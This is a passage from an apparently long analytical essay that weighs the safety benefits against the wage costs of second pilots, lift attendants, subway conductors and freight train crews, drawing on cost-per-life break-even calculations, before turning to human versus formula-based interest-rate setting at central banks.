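UBS also surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017. About 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight, and 17% said they probably would. These answers are old, and people often change their minds about a technology once others have used it safely. UBS asked about flights with no pilots, so the answers are weak evidence of how passengers would feel about flights with one.

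Even mild reluctance among passengers to fly with one pilot could cancel an airline's saving. On a flight with 140 passengers, the second pilot costs about $4.30 per passenger, or $600 in total. If tickets cost $150, the airline loses that much when four passengers choose a competitor. Society loses little when passengers switch airlines, but the risk of losing them may determine whether airlines remove the second pilot.

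If passengers would pay an average of $4.30 for a second pilot who made no difference to the risk, reassurance alone would cover the cost. Surveys that ask whether people would board a plane can't show this, because they don't separate reassurance from safety. Single-pilot flying is more likely to start with cargo aircraft, which have no passengers to reassure and would kill far fewer people in an accident. But cargo aircraft also have no cabin crew to check on a lone pilot.

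### What EASA plans to do next

After the study, EASA said it would concentrate on developing better cockpit technology for two pilots. It has in mind a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and protects against security threats. Any later move to fewer pilots would depend on data from normal two-pilot flights. According to the British aviation magazine FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, took this to mean that the move to smaller crews had stalled for now.

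Trying the technology with two pilots first is a good way to get the missing numbers. Airlines could record how often the system detects a drowsy pilot before the other pilot does, how often it raises a false alarm, and which errors only the second pilot catches. After a few million flights, these records would show what the second pilot adds much better than any simulator experiment could. But under the equivalence rule, a single pilot would then have to be as safe as two pilots with the new technology, which is a higher standard than today's.

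## Lifts: why the attendant was not worth keeping

Passenger lifts used to have a crew too. An attendant drove the car with a lever, stopped it level with each floor, worked the doors and decided when the car was full. The attendant was an operator, because the lift could not run without one. Once passengers could run the lift with buttons, an attendant who stayed was mainly a supervisor, and the building's owner had to decide whether supervision was worth a wage.

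### How machines took over the work

An attendant's two main tasks were driving the car and working the doors, and both took practice to do well, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Door Operators*. A 1927 report in the newspaper archive Papers Past describes hand-driven cars stopping several inches out of line with the floor. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), a report for American public radio, describes passengers jumping into a car as it was leaving. If one tripped and lay half in and half out, the attendant had no time to stop.

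Engineers replaced the attendant one task at a time.

| Attendant's task | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Driving to the right floor | Push buttons, and a controller that stops the car at the chosen floor |
| Stopping level with the landing | Automatic levelling |
| Deciding which calls to answer | Group control, which sends one car to each call |
| Working the doors safely | Interlocks that keep the car still while a door is open, and later powered doors |
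| Turning people away from a full car | A weight sensor under the floor |
| Getting help | An alarm and a telephone |

The most important safety device, the brake Elisha Otis invented in 1852, did a job no attendant could have done. If the rope breaks, a spring pushes metal shoes into notches in the guide rails and the car stops (Nichols, 2018, *The Evolution of Elevators*). A car falling freely down a 50-metre shaft would reach the bottom in about three seconds, too fast for a person to do anything useful.

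### Why stopping is usually enough

Most lift faults become harmless if the car stops and stays where it is. Lift designers arrange the machinery so that faults lead to a safe stop, a state that the machine can reach by itself and in which people can wait unharmed for help. Elevator World's *Early Electric Elevator Controllers, Part Two* describes a 1913 catalogue that included a switch to stop a car that had gone too far and another to keep it from moving with a door open.

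The lever in the same catalogue had a button on top that the attendant had to keep pressed while the car was moving. An attendant who collapsed would let go of it, and the car would stop. A lone pilot's collapse is so dangerous because an aircraft has to keep flying, but a lift can stop, so lift makers could deal with the problem before the First World War with a cheap switch. The catalogue recommended the door switch mainly for push-button lifts and described it as an extra safeguard for lifts with an attendant, so some automatic lifts probably had better protection than attended ones.

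A safe stop also makes rescue easier, because nobody has to notice the fault within seconds and the rescuer can come from another part of the city. If one person on duty at $25 an hour answers emergency calls day and night from 5,000 lifts, each carrying 20,000 passengers a year, the wages come to about a fifth of a cent per ride.

Stopping is not always safe. In a fire, passengers need the car to move, and a 1925 Otis design had an emergency switch behind glass that let the attendant run the lift with its doors open. Axios' *Why America is stuck with an elevator crisis* (2025) points out that people who can't use the stairs may be stranded when a lift is out of order. Very tall buildings make the problem worse because walking down takes so long. Nichols reports that newer versions of a widely used building code encourage using lifts for evacuation in buildings over 420 feet. But these problems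 call for backup power, fire-resistant shafts and quick repairs, and an attendant in every car would be an expensive way to deal with them.

### Sixty years of push buttons

Lifts had push buttons long before attendants disappeared. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, begins with an 1886 patent for a design in which the user had to hold the button down until the car arrived. By 1892 an inventor had patented a lift with a button for every floor, which the user had to press only once. Another inventor wrote in 1895 that his controls were for "elevators intended to be operated by unskilled persons", especially in private houses.

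These early lifts worked badly in large buildings. They answered one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait until the first passenger had finished. They could stop accurately only at low speeds, and Gray lists eight steps a passenger had to take, half of which were opening and closing doors. An attendant in a busy office building could collect many people on one trip, so paying one made the service faster as well as safer.

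Otis engineers solved most of these problems in the 1920s. Automatic levelling let fast cars stop accurately, and "collective control" made a car pick up everyone going in the same direction. But one of the systems they designed in 1925 still had an attendant, whose job had shrunk to pressing buttons, working the doors and starting the car. Elevator World attributes this to the inventors' reluctance to remove attendants from large buildings altogether. Some owners compromised by using an attendant at rush hour and push buttons for the rest of the day. The possible savings were already clear by 1927, when an Otis engineer put the cost of attendants for two lifts with 24-hour service at about $4,000 a year.

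Nichols, who also works for Otis, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first "operatorless" lift to 1950, in an office building in Dallas. Passengers had been running simpler lifts for half a century by then, so the 1950 date makes sense only for lifts that also had automatic doors.

### Did a strike end public distrust?

In the popular version of this history, which Henn tells, the public was afraid of automatic lifts until 1945, when New York's attendants went on strike. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry won people over with a soothing recorded voice, a red stop button, a telephone, and advertisements showing children and grandmothers.

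The strike was large. Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945) reported that 11,000 attendants and maintenance workers walked out on 24 September, while Time magazine put the number at 15,000. Thousands of office workers climbed the stairs, even in the Empire State Building. Both sides accepted arbitration on the fifth day, according to Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). The union's own account, SEIU 32BJ's *Our History*, says about 1.5 million New Yorkers refused to cross the picket lines.

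There is much less evidence that the strike changed what people thought of automatic lifts. New York still had 35,000 attendants in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The whole country had 114,473 in 1950 and almost none by 1990, according to Al Día News' *Will robots dis-employ us all?*. In a thesis on the strike, Parziale (2021) treats it as a show of solidarity between workers and traces its effects on labour law.

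Better machines and the cost of wages explain the timing more simply. The Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 attendants, which implies a saving of at least $6,000 a year per attendant. Some passengers were still nervous in 1963, but the young women who refused to board an empty car seem to have feared other passengers more than the machinery.

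The strike may also have mattered because it showed owners that their attendants could close a building. Accident statistics don't include the risk of a strike, but it should count against keeping any post that a system can't run without.

Unions also argued that attendants kept people safe. In 1953 a Chicago union with 4,000 members campaigned against automatic lifts. According to a newspaper clipping in Pessimists Archive, its president said that attendants, who carried badges and had some police powers, could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment buildings. He also told tenants that automatic lifts wouldn't lower their rent.

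Both claims could have been true, even though the union had jobs to protect. But preventing crime is a separate benefit from rescuing people when a lift fails, and buildings had cheaper ways to do it. By 1963 some New York buildings had cameras in their lifts, and one doorman could watch the screens from the lobby. New York's police had no figures showing that crime had risen since automatic lifts became popular.

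Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, checked what had become of the 1950 US census's 271 detailed occupations by 2010 (other accounts give the number as 270). Lift operator was the only one that had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared because demand fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

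Bessen explains that automation usually takes over part of a job, and the remaining work may then grow. By the end of the 19th century, machines did 98% of the work of weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because people bought much more cloth once it was cheaper. Cheaper lifts could not save the attendants' jobs, because the new lifts left them nothing essential to do.

### What an attendant would have to prevent

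If an attendant costs $25 an hour and the lift carries 60 passengers an hour, the attendant adds about 42 cents to the cost of each ride. At the American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, the attendant would have to prevent one death in every 34 million rides to cover that cost.

The Los Angeles Times article *Elevator accident kills woman in Manhattan; such events are rare* (2011) reports an estimated 900,000 lifts in the United States, each carrying 20,000 passengers a year, or 18 billion rides. *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators* (McCann and Zaleski, 2006) puts passenger deaths at about 12 a year, or one in 1.5 billion rides. Hardly any of these lifts had an attendant, so the records directly show the failure rate without a supervisor. For airliners, by contrast, nobody knows how many accidents the pilots prevented.

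Even a perfect attendant could therefore save less than one cent per ride. To pay for themselves by preventing deaths, attendants would have to save the lives of about 530 lift passengers a year.

| Assumptions | Cost of the attendant per ride | Most that preventing every death could save per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 42 cents | 0.9 cents |
| Count all 26 lift deaths a year, including workers | 42 cents | 2.1 cents |
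| Average lift, with all 20,000 rides in a 40-hour week | $2.60 | 0.9 cents |
| Very busy lift, with 600 rides an hour | 4.2 cents | 0.9 cents |

The estimate of the number of rides is uncertain, but it would have to be 44 times too high to change the answer in the first row, and it may well be too low. *Safety Is No Accident*, which Behr wrote for the industry's trade association, gives more than 280 billion trips a year on lifts and escalators together. If half of those are lift rides, a perfect attendant would save about a tenth of a cent per ride.

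Attendants would not prevent every death. Of the 68 people who died as lift passengers while at work between 1992 and 2003, 18 fell into the shaft when a door opened with no car behind it. An attendant in the car on another floor could not have stopped them. More than half of the 26 people killed each year are workers, mostly installing or repairing lifts or working near open shafts, and an attendant would do little to protect them. McCann and Zaleski argue that proper maintenance and inspection could have prevented many lift and escalator deaths, and one mechanic can look after many lifts.

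Injuries are a better argument for attendants than deaths because they are far more common, at about 10,200 a year according to the Los Angeles Times. But preventing every death and injury would cover the 42 cents only if the average injury cost about $720,000, or a twentieth of the value of a life. Elevator World's *Steps for Reducing Accidents* says the most common accident for users is tripping because the car has not stopped level with the floor. An attendant could warn passengers about the step, but one who drove the car by hand would probably stop level with the floor less often than the automatic system does.

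Attendants could also cause harm by making lifts more expensive. About 1,600 Americans a year die falling down stairs, according to Live Science's *Despite Fatal NYC Accident, Elevators Still Safer than Stairs*. Nobody has counted how many trips people make on stairs, so the death rates for stairs and lifts are hard to compare. But if the cost of attendants led owners to install fewer lifts or shut them at night, a small increase in falls could cause more deaths than the attendants prevented.

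### The attendants who remain

A few lifts still have attendants, for reasons that have little to do with mechanical failure. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes a building in Minneapolis where an attendant drives a 1926 lift by hand and passengers call the ride "the bright spot of the day". He operates the lift rather than supervising it, and the old machine is part of the attraction. At the Churchill Downs racecourse in Kentucky, attendants give directions and discreetly check wristbands.

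Some New York apartment buildings also keep lift attendants. Design Observer, drawing on a newspaper report, says that attendants in one building help drunk young women find the right apartment when they come home. Attendants can cost a building hundreds of thousands of dollars, but in buildings that keep them, the security and service are generally considered worth the money. This is fairly good evidence of a benefit, because the residents who receive the service usually also pay for it.

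New York's subway is a harder case. When the Metropolitan Transportation Authority announced that it would reassign two dozen lift operators from five of its deepest stations, people protested. Many passengers at these stations have no practical alternative to the lift and may have to share a closed car with strangers late at night. The protests show that some people valued the attendants, but not how much they would have paid to keep them.

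If a large station lift carries 600 passengers an hour, an attendant paid $25 an hour costs only about 4 cents per passenger. Preventing deaths could justify at most a quarter of that, so reassurance, help and deterring crime would have to be worth at least 3 cents a ride, which seems plausible at busy times. At three in the morning, with ten passengers an hour, the attendant costs $2.50 per passenger, but that is also when people most want somebody there. The authority would also need to compare attendants with cameras and an intercom. Because it planned to move the attendants to other jobs in the station, the true cost of keeping them in the lifts is the value of that other work.

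### What other machines can learn from lifts

A designer who wants to do without a supervisor should first check whether the machine can stop safely. If it can, engineers can make every fault they can detect trigger a stop, and people only have to deal with what happens afterwards. This doesn't work for an airliner at 35,000 feet, because it has no safe way to stop.

A safe stop also needs a trigger. Most lift faults are physical events that a simple switch can detect, such as a slack cable or an open door. The faulty fuel gauges on the Tuninter flight showed a normal reading, so an automatic stop that relied on them would never have started. When failures look like normal operation, a machine may need an independent check by a person or other equipment.

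Engineers can also test a lift's protection by causing the failure on purpose. In 1854 Otis stood on a raised platform in front of a crowd and had the rope cut. Engineers can't run such a test for failures they haven't imagined, and those are more likely to matter for a machine that works in the open than for a lift car that moves up and down a shaft.

Lifts also build up a safety record unusually fast. By the rule of three, about 100 million rides without a death would show that the death rate is below the attendant's break-even point of one in 34 million. American lifts carry that many passengers in about two days. Most industries would need years to gather comparable evidence, as lifts did when there were few of them.

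Lift failures are usually small and separate. One stuck car traps a few people, and the lift next to it still works. The main exception is a citywide power cut, which can stop thousands of cars at once and overwhelm a shared rescue service. A stationary car is also rarely in anyone's way, because a lift shaft contains little besides the lift, whereas designers of other machines need to consider where the machine will stop.

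## Trains: the disputed second crew member

Like a lift, a train can stop when something goes wrong, but it may stop in a smoky tunnel or across a road that an ambulance needs. Most trains still have a driver, so the dispute is usually about whether to add a second crew member. Unions and managers on the New York subway and American freight railways have argued about this for more than a decade, with much better figures for the cost of the second person than for the benefit.

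Subway and freight conductors act as a check on the driver and on equipment that can drive or stop the train by itself, but they also do other work. A subway conductor operates the doors, and a freight conductor inspects the train and sets its brakes. The same break-even calculation applies to these mixed jobs, as long as it includes the cost of getting the other work done another way.

### The New York bill

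Most New York subway trains have an operator, who drives from the front, and a conductor, who controls the doors and watches the platform from a cab near the middle. On a one-person train, the operator does both jobs. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) has run some trains this way since 2005, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*, and now does so on the shuttles and on the A, G, M and 5 lines.

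In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill to require a conductor on every train with more than two cars. Supporters had introduced a version of it in every two-year session since 2009, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S4091* (2025). They argued that passengers need trained staff during emergencies in tunnels and on bridges, and that conductors would be among the first to respond to a terrorist attack. The bill's text gives the average rush-hour load as over 10,000 passengers per train, which is several times what a subway train can hold.

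New York's bill requiring two-person subway crews passed 144 to 0 in the Assembly and 57 to 2 in the Senate, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December 2025. According to Lassen (2025), in *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*, she wrote that the bill would cost up to $10 million a year and make it harder for the MTA to benefit from new trains and signals. The legislature has not tried to override the veto.

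### Why the cost is both $10 million and $442 million

Opponents of the bill often gave a much larger figure. In a joint letter, Reinvent Albany (2025), a government watchdog, urged the governor to veto the bill. The letter cited an estimate by the Citizens Budget Commission, a group that monitors public spending, that running every train with one person could save $442 million a year.

The bill would have made the MTA put conductors back on the few trains that run without them, at a cost of up to $10 million. The $442 million is what the MTA might save by removing conductors from all the other trains. The veto allows this but doesn't bring it about. The union says its contract bars the MTA from expanding one-person operation without its agreement. Even with an agreement, the commission's president expects the savings to come gradually, as conductors retire or move to other jobs.

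An earlier estimate, in Streetsblog NYC's *The Price Is Wrong* (2022), put the saving at $221 million a year, exactly half as much. The table converts all three figures into deaths using the American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, and assumes for now that conductors have no benefits other than preventing deaths.

| Decision | Yearly cost of keeping or adding conductors | Deaths they must prevent each year |
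|---|---|---|
| Put conductors on the present one-person trains | Up to $10 million | 0.7 |
| Keep conductors on all other trains, 2022 estimate | $221 million | 16 |
| Keep conductors on all other trains, Citizens Budget Commission | Up to $442 million | 31 |

Someone could reasonably oppose both the bill and the removal of any more conductors, or the reverse. Quoting $442 million as the bill's cost overstates it by a factor of 44.

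### What could prevent 31 deaths a year?

A conductor who sees a passenger caught in the doors can stop the train from leaving. But in 2022 a Q train with a two-person crew dragged a man to his death after the doors caught his clothing. *The $442 Million Question*, an article from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours smaller crews, contrasts this with a 2018 case in London, where a train with a one-person crew dragged a passenger, but the brakes came on automatically and the passenger survived. Two incidents can't settle whether conductors make passengers safer, because nobody counts the passengers whom a conductor noticed in time. Still, conductors would have to prevent a death at the doors every 12 days to cover their cost that way.

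Suicide kills far more people. More than 409 people killed themselves on the subway between 2008 and 2021, or about 29 a year. Even preventing all of these deaths would be worth only about $415 million a year, and a conductor in the middle of a train can do nothing for somebody who jumps in front of it. Doors along the platform edge clearly can prevent such deaths. After Seoul installed them, according to the same article, deaths on its subway fell from 70 in 2003 to 2 in 2010, though other things may also have changed in those seven years.

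The effect of conductors on crime is harder to assess. Supporters of two-person crews think a uniformed conductor deters attackers and can call the police. Railway Supply's *Hochul vetoes two-person subway crews mandate for NYC* reports that Hochul said subway crime was at its lowest level in 16 years, and the Manhattan Institute attributes most of the recent improvement to extra police. Since nearly all trains had conductors throughout, these figures don't show whether conductors help. Comparing one-person and two-person trains on similar lines at the same time of night would be more useful.

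The best safety argument for a second person is evacuation, because a single driver can't easily guide people out of a long train in a dark tunnel. If a conductor's help saved 100 lives in a fire, it would be worth about $1.4 billion, or a little over three years of the larger saving. Evacuations alone would therefore cover the cost only if conductors saved that many lives about every three years.

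The MTA may already have the records to test this. Ten million dollars is about 2% of $442 million, so the present one-person trains probably do without roughly 2% of the conductors the subway would otherwise need. If conductors prevent just enough deaths to cover their cost, those trains should have had about 0.7 extra deaths a year, or about 14 in the two decades since 2005. The expected number is lower if the MTA chose quieter services for one-person trains or ran fewer of these trains at first. But the accident reports should still show whether there were even five or six deaths that a conductor would have prevented.

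### What passengers get besides safety

Some of the conductor's value doesn't depend on saving lives. The Transport Workers Union's *New Push for NY Legislation Requiring Two-Person Crews on Subway Trains* (2026) quotes Dustin Jones, a wheelchair user who has ridden only in the conductor's car for 15 years so that he can knock on the cab window if something goes wrong. Rasheta Bunting, who is blind, has been on three trains that stopped between stations and had to be evacuated. Station staff can't help passengers stuck between stations, but the driver and the emergency services can.

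The union also commissioned a February 2026 poll of 1,517 transit riders, which found that 87% supported a law requiring two-person crews. Only 52% of the riders were from New York City. The rest were from northern New Jersey and Long Island, and some may rarely use the subway.

The answers also depended heavily on the question. Only 61% opposed moving to one-person crews, so at least a quarter of the sample supported the law without opposing the change it would prevent. Respondents also didn't have to consider the cost. The subway carries more than a billion passengers a year, so conductors cost less than 44 cents a ride, close to the 42 cents for the lift attendant in the previous section. It would be more useful to ask riders whether they would rather have a conductor or more frequent trains for the same money.

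### Counting other cities' crews

While the bill was waiting for the governor's decision, researchers at New York University examined how more than 400 subway and commuter lines in 36 cities staff their trains. The Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways* reports that fewer than 6.25% of the lines had two-person crews, and the rest had one person or nobody.

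This is good evidence that one-person operation is practical in big cities. Reinvent Albany's *94% of World's Subways Operated by One Person* (2025) overstates the result by extending it to the whole world and describing the sample as the 270 biggest lines. The institute lists only 14 countries, leaving out India, Russia and Brazil, and its sample includes commuter railways as well as subways.

More importantly, the comparison covers crew sizes but not accidents. Other cities may have straighter platforms, shorter trains, better cameras or doors along the platform edge, any of which would leave a conductor with less to do. They may also have removed staff to save money and accepted slightly more risk. Comparing injuries per million passengers on lines with similar equipment would give better evidence about safety.

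The Effective Transit Alliance, which campaigns for better public transport, compared the bill to requiring an operator in every lift. The comparison is fair where a train's equipment can take over the conductor's tasks one by one, as happened in lifts. It is less fair in an emergency, because a stuck train may hold more than a thousand people who can't safely wait.

### The contract talks of 2026

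Because the veto left conductors' jobs to negotiation, the union expected the MTA to ask for more one-person trains when their contract expired in May 2026. TWU Local 100's *Questions and Answers on the Contract* lists trains without conductors among the MTA demands that the union defeated in an earlier round of talks.

The 2026 talks broke down over other matters. The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions* (2026) reports that the MTA first asked workers to raise their health insurance contribution from 2% to 12%, and prioritized reducing absences. The two sides reached a tentative two-year deal. The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026) reports that the local union's executive committee rejected it on 20 November, mainly because of tougher penalties for frequent absence. The larger executive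 board later rejected it too (The Chief, *Chiarello suspended by Local 100's executive board*, 2026). So a year after the veto, most trains still have conductors and the MTA has saved none of the $442 million.

### The federal rule for freight trains

The freight dispute grew out of a disaster in Canada in July 2013. A driver working alone parked a train carrying crude oil for the night on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The train rolled away with nobody on board and derailed in the town, where the oil exploded and burned, killing 47 people. A month later the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the United States, asked its advisers to review crew sizes, according to the court opinion published by FindLaw.

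The agency then proposed a minimum crew size in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* reports that a court threw out the withdrawal because the agency had not followed proper procedure. The agency made a new proposal in 2022 and issued a final rule in April 2024.

The federal rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (eCFR, 2024), requires at least two crew members on most trains. Smaller railways can run some trains with one person if they have a working radio, an emergency plan and an alerter, which stops the train if the driver stops responding. Most other one-person trains need special approval, and the railway has to show that they would be "as safe or safer" than trains with two. Because the test is whether safety is at least equal, the railway's savings don't count. The exceptions are narrower for trains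 carrying the most dangerous cargoes.

Two railway associations and six railways challenged the rule in court. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2026) upheld it two to one. The Biden administration had issued the rule, and the Trump administration defended it. The drivers' union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, thanked the Trump administration for doing so.

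### The regulator's reasons

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) describes the rule's benefits in words because the agency lacked the data to put a money value on them. The first benefit it describes is that a second crew member could apply the emergency brake if the driver collapsed while the train was moving. The agency counted this as a benefit "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred".

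Regulators should consider accidents that haven't happened yet, since otherwise they could act only after a disaster. But a driver collapsing on a train is much less dangerous than a pilot collapsing in an aircraft, because an alerter can stop the train. At low speeds the alerter gives a warning about every two minutes, and a train at 20 mph covers two-thirds of a mile in that time. A colleague might react sooner and could also give first aid. Even so, this risk is mainly a reason to require an alerter, as the rule does for the one-person trains it exempts.

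Securing a parked train is a stronger reason for a second crew member. Air brakes can leak, so federal rules don't allow a railway to rely on them to hold an unattended train. Someone has to set hand brakes on the cars and check that they hold with the air brakes released. The agency argues that a lone crew member can't do this without breaking its rules on air brakes and train handling. Some trains are now almost three miles long, which makes any job outside the cab slower. At Lac-Mégantic, a second person might have set more hand brakes or made the same mistake as the driver.

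A failure causes much larger losses when the train carries hazardous cargo. A second person can also help after a derailment, for instance by dealing with a chemical leak or moving part of the train off a road crossing. A lone driver would have to wait for help.

### What the railways reply

The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight railways, argues that nobody has shown two-person crews to be safer. It quotes the regulator, which found no factual evidence in 2009 to support banning one-person crews and concluded in 2019 that accident data didn't support a crew-size rule. The National Transportation Safety Board wrote in 2015 that it had investigated many accidents in which both crew members made mistakes.

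These statements show that the evidence is missing, not that the second person is useless. In 2016, for example, the regulator wrote that it couldn't tell whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones.

The railways also want to put conductors in trucks so they could drive to whichever train needed help. One conductor could then cover several trains, and might reach a fault two miles back sooner than one walking from the locomotive. A system called positive train control stops trains automatically to prevent certain collisions. It guards against some of the errors a second person would watch for, but it can't set a hand brake, and a conductor in a truck may take too long to arrive if a tank car is leaking.

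Other critics think the rule aims at the wrong problem. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Safety Regulations Should Guard Against Unintentional Harm*, a comment on the 2022 proposal, points out that 94% of railway deaths and injuries happen at road crossings or when people trespass on the tracks. It adds that an unnecessary colleague could distract the driver, which would slightly increase h.

### Why the accident rate says little about crew size

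The agency also pointed to a rise in accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022, an increase of 41%. But two-person crews were the norm throughout, so most of these accidents probably happened with a second person on board.

Suppose, generously, that one-person trains went from none of the traffic in 2013 to 5% in 2022, while two-person trains stayed as safe as before. To raise the overall rate to 1.34, the one-person trains would need an accident rate x such that:

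0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × x = 1.34

This gives x ≈ 8.8 accidents per million train miles, more than nine times the rate for two-person trains. A difference that large would be easy to find in the records, so the agency would hardly have needed to rely on a trend.

The rise in accidents has many other possible causes, such as longer trains or less experienced staff. It also doesn't show whether the second crew member has become more or less valuable. If the work is getting harder, that person may catch more mistakes than before, but a rise in accidents despite their presence could also mean that two people aren't much better than one.

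A useful comparison would count accidents per mile for one-person and two-person trains on similar routes, with similar cargoes and equipment. The two sides don't agree on how many railways to include. The short-line railways' association counts 420 small railways with one crew member in the locomotive, while the regulator estimated seven. Part of that gap may come from railways with a second worker on the ground. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how far these trains travel.

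### The missing break-even

The costs are uncertain too. The railways complained that the agency had ignored the biggest one, the wages of crew members they would otherwise have removed. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court rejected this argument, partly because the railway safety law, unlike the Clean Air Act, doesn't require the agency to find that a rule is "appropriate". The court also noted that the agency might approve some one-person trains. It ruled only on whether the rule is lawful, not on whether it is worth the money.

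If a second crew member costs $75 an hour, including benefits, and a freight train averages 25 mph, the second person costs $3 a mile. Valuing each life saved at $14.2 million, they would have to prevent roughly one death every 4.7 million miles to justify that cost. If removing them would double the 2022 rate of human-error accidents, each extra accident would have to do about $2.2 million of damage on average for the second person to break even.

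Based on the regulator's figures, trains covered roughly 700 million miles in 2013, including passenger trains. At $3 a mile, a second person on all of them would cost $2.1 billion a year and would have to prevent about 148 deaths a year to justify that. Railway accidents killed 753 people in 2021. If 94% of them died at crossings or while trespassing, where a second person can rarely help, that leaves about 45 deaths. As with airliners, the second person could be preventing more than 45 deaths a year. But to justify the cost, removing them would have to more than quadruple deaths of this kind, unless it also led to far more property damage.

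A second crew member is easier to justify on trains carrying dangerous cargoes, because an accident can do far more damage than one involving a train of grain. The 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic would be worth $667 million at the American value per life, before counting the destroyed buildings and spilled oil. If trains carrying such cargoes ran 20 million miles a year, a second person on each would cost $60 million a year and would have to prevent one disaster of that size every 11 years to justify the expense. That is still a lot to expect, but including the other damage might double the loss, in which case preventing one every 22 years would be enough.

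So the case for a second person is strongest on trains with hazardous cargo, and the narrower exceptions for those trains make sense. Judging by these figures, two-person crews on other trains would be hard to justify on safety grounds if the railways had another good way to secure and repair the trains. That conclusion could change if sending conductors by truck were expensive, because the railways would save only the difference in cost. If the trucks cost $1 a mile, the second person on board would have to prevent a third fewer deaths to break even.

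### What driverless metros can show

Accident records from driverless metros would help settle the New York dispute because, like lift records, they show how much harm happens with no crew on board. Lines 1, 4 and 14 of the Paris Metro run with no crew, and so does the AirTrain at New York's Kennedy airport.

A conductor who costs 44 cents a ride has to prevent one death in every 32 million rides to be worth the cost. By the rule of three, about 100 million driverless rides without a death that staff could have prevented would show the risk is lower than one in 32 million. A busy metro line carries that many passengers in about a year. An investigator would have to judge which deaths staff could have prevented, and would need several years of records to include rare events such as fires.

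The result would apply only to lines with similar equipment. The driverless lines in Paris have doors along the platform edge, which keep people off the tracks whether or not there is a driver. When a city adds these doors and removes the driver in the same project, the doors may account for the entire fall in deaths, and that fall could hide a small increase in other accidents. Seoul's figures show how large the effect of doors alone might be. Most New York stations have no such doors, so a good record in Paris would be much stronger evidence for driverless trains on a new or rebuilt line than on an old one.

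### Judging a rule when both sides have money at stake

Unions want to keep their members' jobs, and the railways and the MTA want to save on wages. The New York University researchers don't stand to gain in the same way, but they had called the bill "legislative overreach", and the Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor* describes their report as a "credible counternarrative" for the governor. Each side has therefore probably chosen the facts that suit it, though its evidence may still be correct.

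Records are harder to shape than polls or anecdotes, so a regulator should ask each side for the data it holds. The railways know which of their trains ran with one person and which had accidents. Unions can collect members' reports of errors that a colleague caught, with enough detail for others to check. Evidence against a party's own interest deserves extra weight. According to the Manhattan Institute, the transport union's president told a reporter, "It doesn't really matter to us what the data shows." This suggests that the union wouldn't give up conductors even if a study found no effect on safety, but the quote comes from an opponent's article and isn't evidence of what a study would find.

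When there is no good evidence, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the federal rule, a railway has to show that one person is as safe as two, while opponents of the New York bill asked its supporters to show that two are safer than one. Neither side can do this with the present data, so the freight railways mostly lose, and the bill's supporters lost too. A regulator that puts the burden on the railways should therefore make it possible for them to meet it. The federal rule partly does this by requiring an annual safety report from each railway with special approval, but the agency will learn little if it approves too few trains to compare.

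The MTA could learn faster, because it runs many similar trains every day. If the union agreed, the MTA could switch suitable lines to one-person operation a few at a time, in random order, and compare injuries, delays and crime on those lines with the same measures on lines not yet switched. Guaranteeing the conductors' jobs during the trial would delay some of the savings, but it would give the union less reason to object.

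## Central banks: small staffing costs and very large stakes

A central bank's interest rate affects borrowing costs across a whole country. If the rate is too low for too long, prices rise quickly, and if it is too high, companies fail and people lose their jobs. Employing the people who set the rate costs very little compared with the size of the economy they influence. The difficulty is knowing whether their judgment improves the decision at all, whereas with subway conductors it was finding enough benefit to cover a large wage bill.

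In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the policy interest rate. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and five presidents of its regional banks. They are now operators, because the rate would not change without them. They would become supervisors if a formula or an AI model set the rate and they could overrule it.

### What a machine could take over

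Computers already settle payments between banks, and they do a growing share of the forecasting. Choosing the rate would take even less machinery. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula, now known as the Taylor rule, that fits on one line:

i = π + r* + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 0.5 × y

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and 2 is the inflation target, all in per cent. The neutral rate, r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Taylor assumed it was 2%. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which output is above or below the level the economy can sustain.

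For the summer of 2025, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, give US inflation without food and energy as 2.8%. If the output gap was zero, the rule gives:

i = 2.8 + 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 = 5.2%

The Fed's actual rate was about 4.3%. But if the neutral rate is 1% instead of 2%, the rule gives 4.2%, and almost all of the difference disappears. Nobody can observe the neutral rate or the output gap directly, so a formula still depends on human judgment, which people exercise when they choose the inputs rather than at each meeting.

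### What central banks use AI for

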